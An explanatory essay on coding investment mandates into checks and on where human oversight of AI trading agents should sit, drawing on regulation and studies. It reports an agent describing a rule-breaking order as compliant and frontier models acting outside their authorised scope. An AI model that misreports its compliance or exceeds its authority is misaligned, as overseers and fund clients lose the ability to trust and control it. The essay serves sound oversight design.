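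Volatility was too low, and an agent acting as chief risk officer flagged the miss. The CIO agent accepted it because the economy looked late in its cycle, and did not buy riskier assets just to reach 8%. The 25.6% fall comes from a simulation that holds the recommended weights fixed from 1996 to 2026, in which the benchmark would have fallen 34.3%. Ang and colleagues, who run a company in this business, attribute the smaller fall mainly to the portfolio's lower allocation to shares and do not offer it as evidence of performance.

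The committee was meant to approve or reject both misses. Ang and colleagues suggest also requiring it to record its response to each one, which would make it harder to approve the memo without reading it.

Not every bound should be hard, because bounds can conflict. The March portfolio's volatility was slightly below the band's 8% minimum, yet its simulated fall was slightly too deep. Adding enough risk to reach 8% would probably have deepened the fall. If both bounds had been hard, the system might have had no portfolio to propose, and somebody would have had to relax one of them in a hurry.

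But soft targets written this way are weak, because the design treats a simulated fall of 45% the same as one of 25.6%. Either would lead to an entry in the memo. A better clause would add a hard limit of, say, 30% to the 25% target. Each bound should also be labelled as hard or soft. The paper describes the 25% figure as a "maximum drawdown limit" before classing it as a soft target, and a programmer who read only the first description would have blocked the recommendation.

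### Turning a sentence into a check

"No more than 5% in one issuer" needs more detail before it can be programmed. Suppose a fund has $220 million of assets and $20 million of debt, so its net assets are $200 million. It owns $9 million of shares in Company X directly and another $0.8 million through a $20 million holding in an index fund, of which X makes up 4%. The system proposes buying $0.5 million more of X.

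If only direct holdings count, the fund will have $9.5 million in X, which is 4.75% of net assets, and the order passes. With look-through, it will have $10.3 million, or 5.15%, and the order fails. If the denominator is total assets, $10.3 million is 4.7% and the order passes. Net assets is the more cautious denominator, because a fund measured against total assets could make room under the limit by borrowing.

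The mandate also needs to define "issuer." Subsidiaries should count with their parent, or the system could buy X's bonds through a financing arm. Diversified funds should not count as issuers in their own right, since the index fund is 10% of net assets. Governments usually need an exemption. The March 2026 portfolio held 30.4% in US Treasuries of various maturities, all from one issuer.

The next choice is when to measure. The control should check the position the fund would hold after the trade, rather than its current holdings, and count open buy orders as if they had filled. This fund has room for another $0.2 million of X. If the system sends two purchases of $0.15 million a second apart, and the control counts only completed trades, both pass and the fund ends up over the limit. Open sell orders should not create extra room, since they may never fill.

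A price change can also cause a breach without any trade. If X gains 10% and nothing else in the fund moves, the exposure becomes $10.78 million out of $200.98 million, or 5.36%. An immediate sale could be expensive, and in a volatile week the system might sell and buy back repeatedly. A mandate can instead ban further purchases and give the manager a deadline for getting back under 5%. Section 5(c) of the US Investment Company Act makes a similar allowance, in that a fund that met the diversification test when it qualified does not lose its diversified status merely because prices later move.

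A careless check might block every order that leaves the position above 5%. It would then stop the manager from selling $0.5 million of X to reduce the breach, because the fund would still have 5.11% in X afterwards.

A complete clause might read: "Exposure to an issuer and its subsidiaries, held directly or through funds and derivatives, may not exceed 5% of net assets after any purchase, counting open purchase orders at current prices. If prices alone cause a breach, the manager must correct it within ten business days. Governments are exempt." For purchases, the check is to block the order if

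x > 0 and (H + F + D + O + x) ÷ N > 0.05,

where x is the exposure the order would add, H the direct holdings, F the share held through funds, D the exposure through derivatives, O the open purchases and N the net assets. The deadline needs a separate daily check.

Putting the original sentence in an agent's prompt and relying on the model to interpret it is not a reliable substitute for this work. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach. It gave five language models hard rules and lower-priority preferences, then let them trade with pretend money in live markets for about 30 days in April and May 2026. The models' pass rates on the hard rules ranged from 61% to 89%. The cap on any single asset was a recurring problem, often because a model had incorrectly added up its existing holding, its new order and the price change. Models with similar profits could differ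 widely in how well they followed the rules. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both made about 5.7%, but their pass rates were 68% and 88%.

Newer models also make such mistakes. In the simulated market of Luo and colleagues, the engine rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Astra sent no orders in about 42% of its sessions, and each of those counted as a zero, which lowered its rate. Without them its rate would be roughly 15%, against 13% for Fable. Some rejections were not the models' fault, because the standard prompt left out the leverage cap and the record of shares bought that day. With that information added, Astra's rate was still 7.8% and Fable's 12.3%. Ordinary code checked each order, so none of the rejected ones went through.

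Barbieri and colleagues tested whether clearer instructions would help. They gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 24 awkward investment problems, three times each, in which the orders had to satisfy rules about brokerage fees. With no rules in the prompt, 60% of GPT-5.5's answers and 53% of Opus 4.8's were valid. Stating the rules in prose changed this to 58% and 57%. Supplying the arithmetic already worked out raised the figures to 100% and 99%. They conclude that the models fail at computation rather than judgement. That fits GPT-5.5 better than Opus 4.8, because most of Opus 4.8's failures without the rules were answers that gave no amounts. The models had no tools, and a calculator might have closed much of the gap. Still, a few lines of code can do these sums exactly, so there is little reason to give them to a language model.

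Language models may be more useful for drafting the code. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts rules from policy documents, with their scope, conditions and exceptions, and reports that the results closely match rules written by people. The documents were about AI governance, not investment. A model that turned "no more than 5% in one issuer" into code would also have to choose the denominator, which is a decision for the board.

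### The objective as part of the mandate

Even if every limit is precise, the objective still needs the same approval, as Aldridge and Krawciw argue. Automation makes this more pressing because software will pursue a flawed objective as reliably as a sound one.

Aldridge and Krawciw simulate a trading system whose position can never exceed 1.5 units in either direction, to show how far its behaviour can shift within that limit. At first the system trims its positions slightly when trading costs rise. Partway through, they make it react six times as strongly. Its position rarely reaches the limit before the change but does so in a quarter of periods afterwards. No order fails a check, because the position never exceeds the limit. The simulation shows that limits can miss such a shift, but it doesn't measure how often one happens, because Aldridge and Krawciw wrote the change into it.

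A two-asset fund shows why the choice matters. Its mandate allows 40–80% in shares and the rest in Treasury bills, with no borrowing and a tracking error of at most 6% against a benchmark of 60% shares and 40% bills. Assume that bills are riskless and that shares have volatility of 16% and return 4 percentage points a year more than bills.

If the objective is the highest expected return, the system puts 80% in shares, the most it may. Suppose instead that the objective is expected return minus 1.5 times the variance of returns. With a fraction w in shares, the system then maximises

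0.04w − 1.5 × 0.16² × w²,

which is highest at w = 0.04 ÷ (2 × 1.5 × 0.0256), or about 52%. Tracking error is 3.2% for the first portfolio and 1.3% for the second, so both pass every check. If shares then fell by 40%, the first would lose 32% and the second 21%. On a $1 billion fund the difference is over $110 million. Changing the 1.5 to 1 would raise the second portfolio's share allocation to 78%, so an engineer who edited that one number would have moved about a quarter of the fund.

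The first objective might suit a fund whose members retire in forty years, and the second might suit a fund that has to pay out soon. The mandate should therefore include the objective in words, the formula that implements it, the time horizon, and constants such as the 1.5.

Experiments with language models give the argument some support. Luo and colleagues told some agents to seek good returns for the risk within the rules, and others to maximise profit. Orders from all three models failed more often under the profit instruction, although the rules were identical. The comparison is loosely controlled, because the agents faced different price histories and the first instruction also reminded them of the rules.

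The choice of objective matters more when the limits leave more room. Norway's limits keep its fund so close to the benchmark that even a poorly chosen objective could not move it far. The 6% cap in the IPS of Ang and colleagues leaves far more room. A board could tighten the limits instead of examining the objective, but it would give up much of what it pays an active manager for. If the formula is too technical for the trustees, the chief investment officer can show them which portfolios it selects and what each would lose in a crash.

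### Testing the code against the text

Before the system trades, someone who did not write the code should work out from the mandate's text alone which sample orders ought to pass. The table does this for the 5% clause. It starts with the fund above, which has net assets of $200 million and $9.8 million in Company X, including the part held through the index fund.

| Sample order | Exposure to X afterwards | Correct result | Mistake it would catch |
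|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $0.1 million of X | 4.95% | Pass | The code blocks everything |
| Buy $0.2 million of X | 5.00% | Pass | The code blocks at 5%, not above it |
| Buy $0.3 million of X | 5.05% | Block | The code leaves out the index fund |
| Buy $0.15 million of X with another $0.15 million purchase open | 5.05% | Block | The code ignores open orders |
| Buy $6 million of the index fund | 5.02% | Block | The code looks through old holdings but not new orders |
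| Sell $0.5 million of X after it gains 10% | 5.11% | Pass | The code blocks sales that reduce a breach |
| Buy $0.1 million of X after it gains 10% | 5.41% | Block | The code excuses all breaches that began with prices |

Every other clause needs its own set of test orders, including orders with missing or stale data. The tester should also check the reason for each rejection, because the software can reject an order for the wrong reason. Luo and colleagues' engine reports every rule that an order breaks. In one of their records, an agent tried to sell 900 shares at $118.10, 15.4% above the previous close, in a market that limited daily moves to 10%. It had also bought 100 of the shares that day and could not resell them until the next. The engine reported both violations, while the agent's explanation included the 15.4% rise but still described the order as compliant. If the price rule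 had been missing from the code, the resale rule would have blocked the order anyway, and a tester who checked only whether the order was rejected would not have noticed the missing rule.

Comparing the system's portfolios with those of a trusted model cannot replace such tests. Barbieri and colleagues ran five simple programs, most of them with deliberate faults, through 120 scenarios. The program whose portfolios overlapped most with the reference portfolio, by 94% on average, met all the rules in only 58% of its runs. It chose the right investments but split the orders in ways that added needless fees.

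Some of the tester's answers will probably differ from the programmer's because the clause is unclear. The board, or whoever set the limit, should then decide what it meant and amend the text. If the programmer resolves the ambiguity only in the code, the next person to rewrite the code will also have to guess what the clause means.

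## Where human oversight should sit

Once the limits are in code, the people responsible for the system still have to decide when to check what it does. They could approve each order before it is sent, approve the design and limits once and then let the system trade, or write fixed rules that ordinary software applies to every order. They could also monitor it during the day or review its results later. Most firms will need more than one of these, and skilled people have limited time to divide among them.

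Regulators leave much of the choice to firms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, consulted on draft practices for AI from 10 June to 22 July 2026, according to its *Summary of document history* (2026). In the final version, published in October, the FSB asks firms to define when an AI agent must seek human approval. It also says oversight should be more intensive for riskier or more important uses and should reflect the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

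The table compares the five places for a system that sends 1,000 orders a day.

| Where people decide | What they can catch | What they tend to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each order | Orders that break no rule but make no sense | Rare errors among many sound orders | About 33 hours of review a day |
| Design and limits | A bad objective or a missing limit, before any money is at risk | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | Weeks of expert time for each design |
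| Fixed checks on every order | Every order that breaks a coded rule | Anything the rules do not measure | Engineering, and a delay on each order |
| Patterns of behaviour | Risks that build up over many orders | Losses that happen faster than staff can react | Staff on duty whenever the system trades |
| Results | High trading costs and persistent losses | Faults hidden by luck | The loss has already happened |

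### Approving every order

Suppose the system places 1,000 orders a day, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of breaching a limit. The chance of at least one breach in a day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Spending two minutes reviewing each order would take about 33 hours a day, which is more than four people can cover in eight-hour shifts. One person working eight hours would have about 29 seconds per order.

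Real breaches are unlikely to be independent, because all the orders come from the same model and share its faults. The system might send no bad orders for 19 days and then 20 on the twentieth. The average is still one a day, but the reviewers would face all 20 at once, after weeks in which they were right to approve everything.

Hardly anyone proposes that humans approve every order. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale and suggests human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, also favours human review of irreversible or high-impact actions, and suggests that some may need two people to authorise them. The FSB's recommendations do not bind firms,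 but national regulators can adopt them, so the bank has a reason to argue for flexible guidance, which it does throughout the response.

Selective approval takes much less time. If a fixed rule sends only the largest 1% of orders to a person, ten orders a day need review. Even at 20 minutes each, ten times as long as before, the reviews take three hours and 20 minutes a day.

IMDA's framework also suggests refusing an action by default if the human approver is unreachable. That is sensible for a payment to an unknown account, but it may not be safe for a fund, because the blocked order may be a sale that would bring the fund back under its 5% limit. The mandate should therefore exempt small orders that reduce a breach, or name a second approver.

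In the EU, a system can fall under the rules on algorithmic trading even if a trader must approve its orders. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), treats trading as algorithmic if an algorithm determines any parameter of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity. If an agent proposes 50,000 shares at €20 and a trader clicks "approve", that is algorithmic trading. If the agent only suggests that the company looks cheap, and the trader chooses the quantity, price and time and executes the order without an algorithm, it is not.

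### How well people check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, or to overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it. Much of the evidence comes from outside finance, but *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) tested it on lending as well as hiring. The researchers asked 1,400 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make decisions with advice from an AI system. Some were advised by a discriminatory system and others by one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that participants needed guidance on when to override the advice.

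In a laboratory experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students performed a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that warned of most problems but not all. The instruments gave both groups all the information they needed. When the computer gave no warning, the students who had it responded correctly to 59% of the problems, while those without it responded correctly to 97% of the same problems.

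Rare breaches are also harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Breaches in the example above are rarer still, at 0.1% of orders. If the reviewers also missed 30% of them, the chance of letting through at least one bad order a day would be 1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%, even after 33 hours of work.

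None of these experiments involved approving trades, so the percentages do not apply directly to that work. Professional reviewers may do better than students because they have more training and more to lose, or worse because they have to stay alert for months rather than an afternoon.

Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, another submission to the FSB, calls this problem "oversight decay", meaning that formal approval continues after it has become routine. IMDA suggests treating a low rate of human overrides and very short response times as warning signs. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If one order in 1,000 is a breach, a perfect reviewer who sees 1,000 orders a day would still reject nothing on 37% of days, and on those days would have the same override rate as a reviewer who approves everything unread.

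A firm can test its human reviewers by planting faulty orders that cannot reach the market. A reviewer who rejects 48 of 50 planted orders over a few months is reading them. One who rejects only 30 is missing too many, and the firm should reduce the reviewer's workload or stop counting the review as a control.

A human check is real only if the reviewer has the right to decide, enough information, and time to act. The right to decide means that a refusal stops the order and that the portfolio manager cannot overturn the refusal alone. The information should include the position after the trade, the limits that apply, and the age of the data. It should not consist mainly of the agent's account of its reasoning, which IMDA warns may not be faithful. In the simulated market described earlier, for example, an agent noted that its price was 15.4% above the previous close and still called the order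 compliant. Twenty-nine seconds might be enough time to spot a misplaced decimal point, but not to judge whether a $10 million purchase makes sense.

### Approving the design

CFA Institute's post argues for moving accountability to the system's design. In its opening example, a portfolio rebalances at 3:07 a.m. while everyone responsible for it is asleep. No one can approve that trade as it happens, but people can approve in advance the volatility threshold that triggers it and the limits on what the system can buy. The post recommends approving such settings through the same channels as an investment policy statement. It also recommends separating the authority to change the system from the responsibility for running it, so that no team can quietly give its own system more freedom.

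Reviewing a system's design uses expert time efficiently. Five people who spend two weeks on a design use about 400 hours, as much as 12 days of approving individual orders, and their decision may govern the system for a year. They can also examine questions that don't come up when someone looks at a single order, such as whether the objective rewards the wrong behaviour.

One objection is that people can only approve behaviour they have seen or imagined. JPMorgan Chase notes that an agent's behaviour may emerge only when it acts, so controls applied while building it may not be enough. Testing can also miss rare breaches. If a firm runs an agent 1,000 times under realistic conditions and sees no breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of a clean test (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 1,000 orders a day, that rate means three breaches a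 day. The firm would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the upper bound to 0.01%, and the conclusion would hold only while markets resembled the test.

CFA Institute's post acknowledges a different weakness, which it calls governance drift. A firm widens a parameter because the system keeps requesting overrides, and never tightens it again. After several such changes, the system has more freedom than anyone meant to give it. Guidance for US brokers from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, suggests a remedy, which is to document the reason for each change to a limit and make sure that temporary changes are reversed.

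The post also describes accountability as distributed across design, approval and oversight. That is accurate, but after a loss, each of the three groups can blame the other two. JPMorgan Chase addresses this by naming the people who own the system, its approved use and its controls. Naming them does not make the design more predictable, but it makes someone responsible for answering when a client asks about a pattern of trades.

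The post recommends that, as well as approving the design, the investment committee regularly discuss how often the agent operates near its limits, where people have overridden it, and how its behaviour changes with the market. Approving the design covers most of what matters when a system follows a fixed formula. I think approval is necessary but not sufficient for a probabilistic system, because the committee is approving a range of behaviour whose extremes it has probably not seen.

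### Fixed checks at the point of execution

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes controlling agents at the point where a decision becomes an action, based on how institutions supervise powerful people. For example, independent sources must confirm certain facts, such as a doctor's registration, before a patient can receive a controlled drug, but nobody monitors the doctor's thoughts. Similarly, an agent could plan however it likes but would have no power to carry out a high-risk action until others had confirmed that the conditions for it hold.

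His examples are medical prescriptions and software releases, but the procedure would also work for trading. Suppose an agent tries to buy $8 million of a corporate bond.

1. The agent declares the purchase to a control system, which gives it an identification number and lists the evidence required.
2. The custodian confirms that the fund has the cash. A separate risk system confirms that the position would stay within the limits, and a pricing service confirms that the price is close to the market's. Each signs its answer digitally, along with the identification number and an expiry time.
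3. The control system verifies the signatures and applies a fixed rule to the evidence. If anything is missing or out of date, it refuses.
4. If the purchase passes, the control system sends the order itself or gives the agent permission for that order only. It records the decision in a log that reveals tampering.

The agent cannot forge the evidence because it does not have the signing keys. It also cannot reuse last week's cash confirmation, which has a different identification number.

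For a probabilistic system, the main advantage of the check is that it does not depend on predicting the model. Two runs of an agent may produce different orders, but the check always gives the same result for the same order and evidence. In the earlier example, for every limit that the check measures correctly, the chance of sending at least one breaching order in a day falls from 63% to nearly zero, and the 33 hours of human review are no longer needed. However, an error in the check would affect every order of the same kind, which is why the test orders in the previous section matter.

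IMDA also prefers rules built into the system to instructions in a prompt, especially for higher-risk actions. It gives the example of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director chooses which records the agent may use and caps the total transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. This is the company's own account of its product, but it shows how a person can make one decision a month and still limit every payment. In 2026, AI developers reported frontier models acting outside their authorised scope, which is another reason not to rely on instructions alone.

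A fixed check catches only what its rules cover. Suppose a system may hold up to 5% in any one company, and it buys 4% in each of twelve chipmakers. Every purchase passes, yet the fund ends up with 48% in one industry. A 30% fall in chipmakers' shares would cost the fund 14.4% of its value. A cap on each industry would have prevented this, but only if someone had thought to set one. Even then, the system could build up a similar risk by buying companies in different industries that all depend on cheap borrowing.

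Salfeld-Nebgen accepts much of this criticism. His model does not determine which actions are high-risk or whether a rule is right, and it does not stop an agent from reaching a harmful goal through a series of permitted steps. He replies that human institutions have the same gap, since a doctor can write a valid prescription for a bad reason. He suggests human review of unusual patterns to help close it. The comparison is less reassuring for trading, because software can take a thousand permitted steps in a minute, while a doctor writes perhaps a few dozen prescriptions a day.

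A digital signature proves who confirmed a fact, but the fact may be wrong, or may stop being true between the check and the trade. Expiry times reduce the second risk, and a share price would need a shorter one than a broker's licence. Collecting several confirmations also slows every order, so Salfeld-Nebgen limits the full procedure to high-stakes actions. He presents a working prototype but does not report how well it performs. Firms have much longer experience with the basic idea of checking an order outside the system that produced it, because financial law already requires such checks.

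### Pre-trade controls, blocks and the kill function

RTS 6 is the EU's detailed set of rules for investment firms that use algorithmic trading. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must set limits on the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses. As adopted by the European Commission in July 2016, RTS 6 also requires price collars, ceilings on the value and volume of an order, message limits and execution throttles. Message limits stop the firm from sending too many new orders, changes and cancellations. Execution throttles switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

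A firm may still want to send an order that a control has blocked. RTS 6 permits this only in exceptional circumstances, temporarily and for a specific trade. The risk function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

ESMA's briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which firms must have, from soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A hard block stops the order, and traders may not override it themselves, even with another person's consent, without a thorough review of the block's settings. The risk and compliance functions must take part in any change to those settings. If a trader can dismiss a block at the desk, or get around it by splitting the order, ESMA does not count it as hard. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold, and the trader may override it. Unlike a soft target in the mandate, a soft block pauses a single order and does not concern the portfolio's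 results.

The briefing followed a review that ESMA began after a flash crash in Nordic markets in May 2022. A trader at Citigroup in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order worth $444 billion. According to the British regulators, who fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024, its controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had seen a pop-up containing 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all at once. The trader formally had the right to stop the order, but the warning was easy to dismiss and almost useless as information.

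ESMA now recommends that overriding a soft block require an active step, such as re-entering the order's details. That would probably have helped in Citigroup's case, because the trader would have had to type the wrong figure twice. It would help less with an agent's order, since the person re-entering the details might copy them.

Controls also have to add orders together. Trading software often splits a large "parent" order into small "child" orders. Suppose a $10 million purchase becomes 100 orders of $100,000, and a fault makes the software start again each time it finishes. A $20 million limit per order would never stop it. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total. In this example, those checks would stop the software at $10 million.

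The briefing also covers AI-generated trading signals. Firms should design their controls for the full range of possible signals, including those from non-deterministic technology. If an agent usually proposes orders of around $1 million but proposes $50 million in one run out of a thousand, the controls should be able to handle the $50 million order.

The kill function is an emergency control that must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that one decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them, though this does not require a single piece of software with one button. Cancelling orders does not reverse trades. If a system has sent $50 million of orders and the market has filled $30 million, the kill function cancels the other $20 million and the fund still owns the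 $30 million. Someone must also shut down the algorithm, or it may send new orders.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers and dealers with market access to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, as well as orders that look erroneous or duplicated. These financial controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a client's agent cannot loosen them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

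Both sets of rules rely on people to set the controls, authorise exceptions and respond to alerts, but neither requires a person to approve each order. The rules protect the market and the firm that sends the order, which is often the manager's broker. A broker may reject an order that exceeds the manager's credit limit, but it has no reason to know that a pension fund's trustees allow only 5% in one company. The manager therefore needs its own checks that orders comply with the mandate.

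### Watching behaviour and reviewing results

Watching a system over time can reveal risks that no single order shows. CFA Institute's post calls this shifting oversight "from trades to trajectories". A risk officer who looks at the whole portfolio each morning would probably notice the twelve chipmakers by the third or fourth purchase. How often a system reaches its limits is another useful signal. In Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation, the system reached its limits much more often after they changed its behaviour, although no order failed a check.

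RTS 6 requires people to monitor algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. ESMA expects both the trader responsible for the algorithm and an independent risk function to take part. It does not consider the head of the trading desk independent of the desk's traders. An IT department does not qualify either, because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge the traders.

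Speed is the main limit on human oversight. If an alert takes five seconds to appear, a system that sends 100 orders a second can send 500 in that time, and people then need time to understand the alert. In August 2012, a software fault cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

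Sending staff more alerts can make oversight worse. Suppose a monitor tests 20 measures of behaviour every five minutes for eight hours a day, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Staff would then get about 19 false alarms a day (96 × 20 × 0.01), and would soon treat real alerts as false too. It is better to interrupt them only for a few serious measures and collect the rest in a daily report.

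Firms may also use AI to monitor AI, as IMDA suggests. Certavixx Technologies, which promotes its own approach to assuring such systems, warns that a monitor that shares models or data with the system it checks may also share its errors. If both use the same faulty price, the monitor will not detect the error.

Reviewing results is the least demanding form of oversight, and JPMorgan Chase considers periodic human review or spot checks adequate for low-risk systems. How quickly a review can find a problem depends on what it measures. Suppose a fault costs a fund 0.5% a year relative to its benchmark, and the fund's tracking error is 2%. Reviewers would normally want the average annual shortfall to be at least two standard errors from zero before ruling out bad luck. The standard error after T years is 2% ÷ √T, so they would have to wait 64 years.

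Trading costs can reveal a fault much sooner. If the cost of an order varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and a fault adds 0.05% to each order, the reviewers need (2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05)², or 400, independent orders to detect it. This system sends that many in less than half a day. Returns matter most to the asset owner but are among the slowest measures to reveal a fault, so a review of results should begin with costs, rejected orders and differences between intended and actual holdings, which reveal faults quickly.

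### Matching oversight to the possible loss

An agent that can send orders can do far more harm than the same agent with read-only access. Certavixx Technologies argues that controls should therefore depend on a system's authority, not on whether its maker calls it an "agent". For an investment system, the main questions are how fast it acts, how easily someone can reverse its actions, and how much the fund could lose before a person stops it.

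A rough estimate of that loss is

L = n × s × c × t,

where n is the number of orders a minute, s the average size of an order, c the fraction of its value lost in reversing it, and t the number of minutes a person needs to notice the problem and stop the system. Suppose that a system managing $200 million sends 60 orders a minute of $100,000 each. Reversing a trade costs 1%, and staff need ten minutes to react. The possible loss is $600,000, or 0.3% of the fund.

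If the board will accept a loss of only $200,000 from such a fault, human monitoring is too slow. The firm should add a fixed check that stops the system after $20 million of orders in any ten minutes, since 1% of $20 million is $200,000. At 60 orders a minute, a fault would trigger the stop in a little over three minutes. A person then decides whether to restart the system, and can take as long as necessary because nothing is trading.

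The table extends this rule to other situations. Every permitted action also needs an approved design and fixed checks.

| Situation | Example | Where human judgement should go |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, easy to reverse, small possible loss | Daily rebalancing between large index funds | The design and limits, followed by sampled results |
| Fast, with small orders that could add up to a large loss | Hundreds of share orders an hour | The level of an automatic stop, and the decision to restart |
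| Slow enough to review, and either large or hard to reverse | Buying $8 million of a rarely traded bond | Approval of the individual order |
| A gradual build-up through permitted trades | Twelve chipmakers at 4% each | Regular review of the whole portfolio, with power to halt purchases |
| Fast, hard to reverse, and with a loss that no check can cap | Selling call options on shares the fund does not own | Before deployment, by refusing permission |

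An action can move from one row to another when markets change. A corporate bond that costs 0.5% to sell in a calm month may cost 5% in a crisis. The threshold for human approval should therefore be based on how much money the fund could lose at current trading costs, not on a fixed order size. More orders will then need approval in a crisis, when reviewers are busiest. If they cannot keep up, the firm should have the system trade less rather than shorten the reviews.

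## Revising the mandate

Someone will eventually want to change a limit, often because the system keeps reaching it. The request may be sensible, but the people who make it usually want the limit loosened, and they tend to ask when keeping to it looks expensive. A fixed procedure requires them to justify the change before anyone edits the code.

### From a request to a working limit

A mandate needs regular reviews because its assumptions can go out of date without any visible problem. UK pension trustees must review their statement of investment principles at least every three years, and without delay after a significant change in investment policy. Events such as a new law, a conflict between two clauses, or a run of blocked orders should also trigger a review of any mandate. In the design by Ang and colleagues, the "CIO agent" states what would invalidate its recommended portfolio. Trustees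 could write a similar list for the mandate. For example, if their 6% cap on tracking error assumes that the employer can cover a shortfall, they should review the cap when the employer's credit rating falls.

Anyone involved, including the trading desk, may suggest a change, but a named person should sign the proposal. An agent can supply the count of blocked orders but should not be able to submit the proposal, or the trustees may get one every time an order fails. The proposal should state the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change, and disclose whether the proposer's pay depends on the result.

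An analyst independent of the proposer then runs the system under each limit and compares the resulting portfolios and their potential losses. Because the system is probabilistic, one run under each limit is not enough, but a hundred would show whether the change affects the typical portfolio or only the extremes. The analyst should also check the other limits, since raising the cap on tracking error has no effect if the cap on shares is what constrains the system.

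The proposal then goes to whoever set the limit. If the client is an institution, the manager has to check that the person signing has the authority to. The Investment Association's *Model Discretionary Investment Management Agreement* (2021), a template from the British trade body for investment managers, includes a schedule for the client's authorised persons and the form of their instructions.

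When the board votes to change a limit, the new one should not take effect immediately, because the code still contains the old one. If the board loosens a limit, the new text must come into force before the new code, or the system could trade outside its mandate. If the board tightens a limit, the code should change first, for the same reason. A tighter limit also needs a transition period for existing holdings. If the board cuts the cap on any one company from 5% to 4%, a holding of 4.6% would immediately breach the new cap, so the amendment should ban further purchases and give the manager a few weeks to sell the excess.

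The tracking error limit may appear in several places. An optimiser might use 6% as a constraint, a pre-trade control might block orders that would take tracking error above 6%, and an agent's prompt might mention the figure. If engineers raise the limit to 7% only in the optimiser, the system will propose portfolios whose orders the control rejects. After the update, someone who did not write the code should rerun all the test orders and add new ones that would leave tracking error at 6.9%, 7% and 7.1%, of which only the first two should pass.

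### Whose consent the law requires

Under section 13(a) of the Investment Company Act, a US mutual fund needs a shareholder vote to change its policies on borrowing, lending and industry concentration, or any other policy it has designated as fundamental.

Section 8(b), in the U.S. Code's *Registration of investment companies*, does not list tracking error among its policies. A fund can therefore raise its tracking-error limit without a vote unless it chose to make that limit fundamental. Portfolio turnover, a measure of how much a fund trades, is on the list, but section 13(a) does not mention it. If an adviser replaced quarterly trading with software that trades every hour, the extra turnover alone would not normally require a vote.

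The required majority is less than it sounds. Under section 2(a)(42) of the Act, also in the U.S. Code, a change passes with the lesser of two totals:

- 67% of the votes present at the meeting, if the holders of more than half of all votes are present or represented by proxy
- more than half of all votes

In a fund with 100 million shares and one vote per share, about 33.5 million votes are enough if just over 50 million shares are represented. If 90 million are represented, 67% of them would be 60.3 million, so the lower threshold of just over 50 million applies.

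When a fund asks its shareholders to approve a change to its mandate, the hard part is getting half the votes represented. *Confronting the Growing Burden of Fund Proxy Campaigns* (Cellupica, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 30% of retail investors and 80% of institutions vote. Retail investors hold 88% of mutual fund assets, so those rates imply a turnout of about 36% before the fund starts soliciting votes. The paper examines 73 funds that asked to change from diversified to non-diversified, in many cases because a few giant technology companies had grown so much. The proposals cost $66 million, or more than $900,000 a fund, and over a third needed at least one adjournment. On average, 85% of the shares represented were voted in favour. The paper reports that 92% of the proposals passed and six failed for lack of a quorum. Those six appear to be all the failures.

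Cellupica and colleagues work for the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association, and want the SEC to let funds replace some of these votes with board approval and advance notice. The cost of holding the votes supports their case. But the Act's opening section lists changing the character of a fund's business without its investors' consent among the harms the Act is meant to prevent, and people who ignore a ballot will probably ignore a notice too. The paper also proposes a compromise, with a quorum of just over a third and at least 75% of votes in favour. About 25% of all shares would then be enough to approve a change, compared with 33.5% now. In September 2026, the SEC proposed simpler procedures for such votes, but none of the changes described in Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Modernize The Proxy Solicitation Rules* would alter the required majority.

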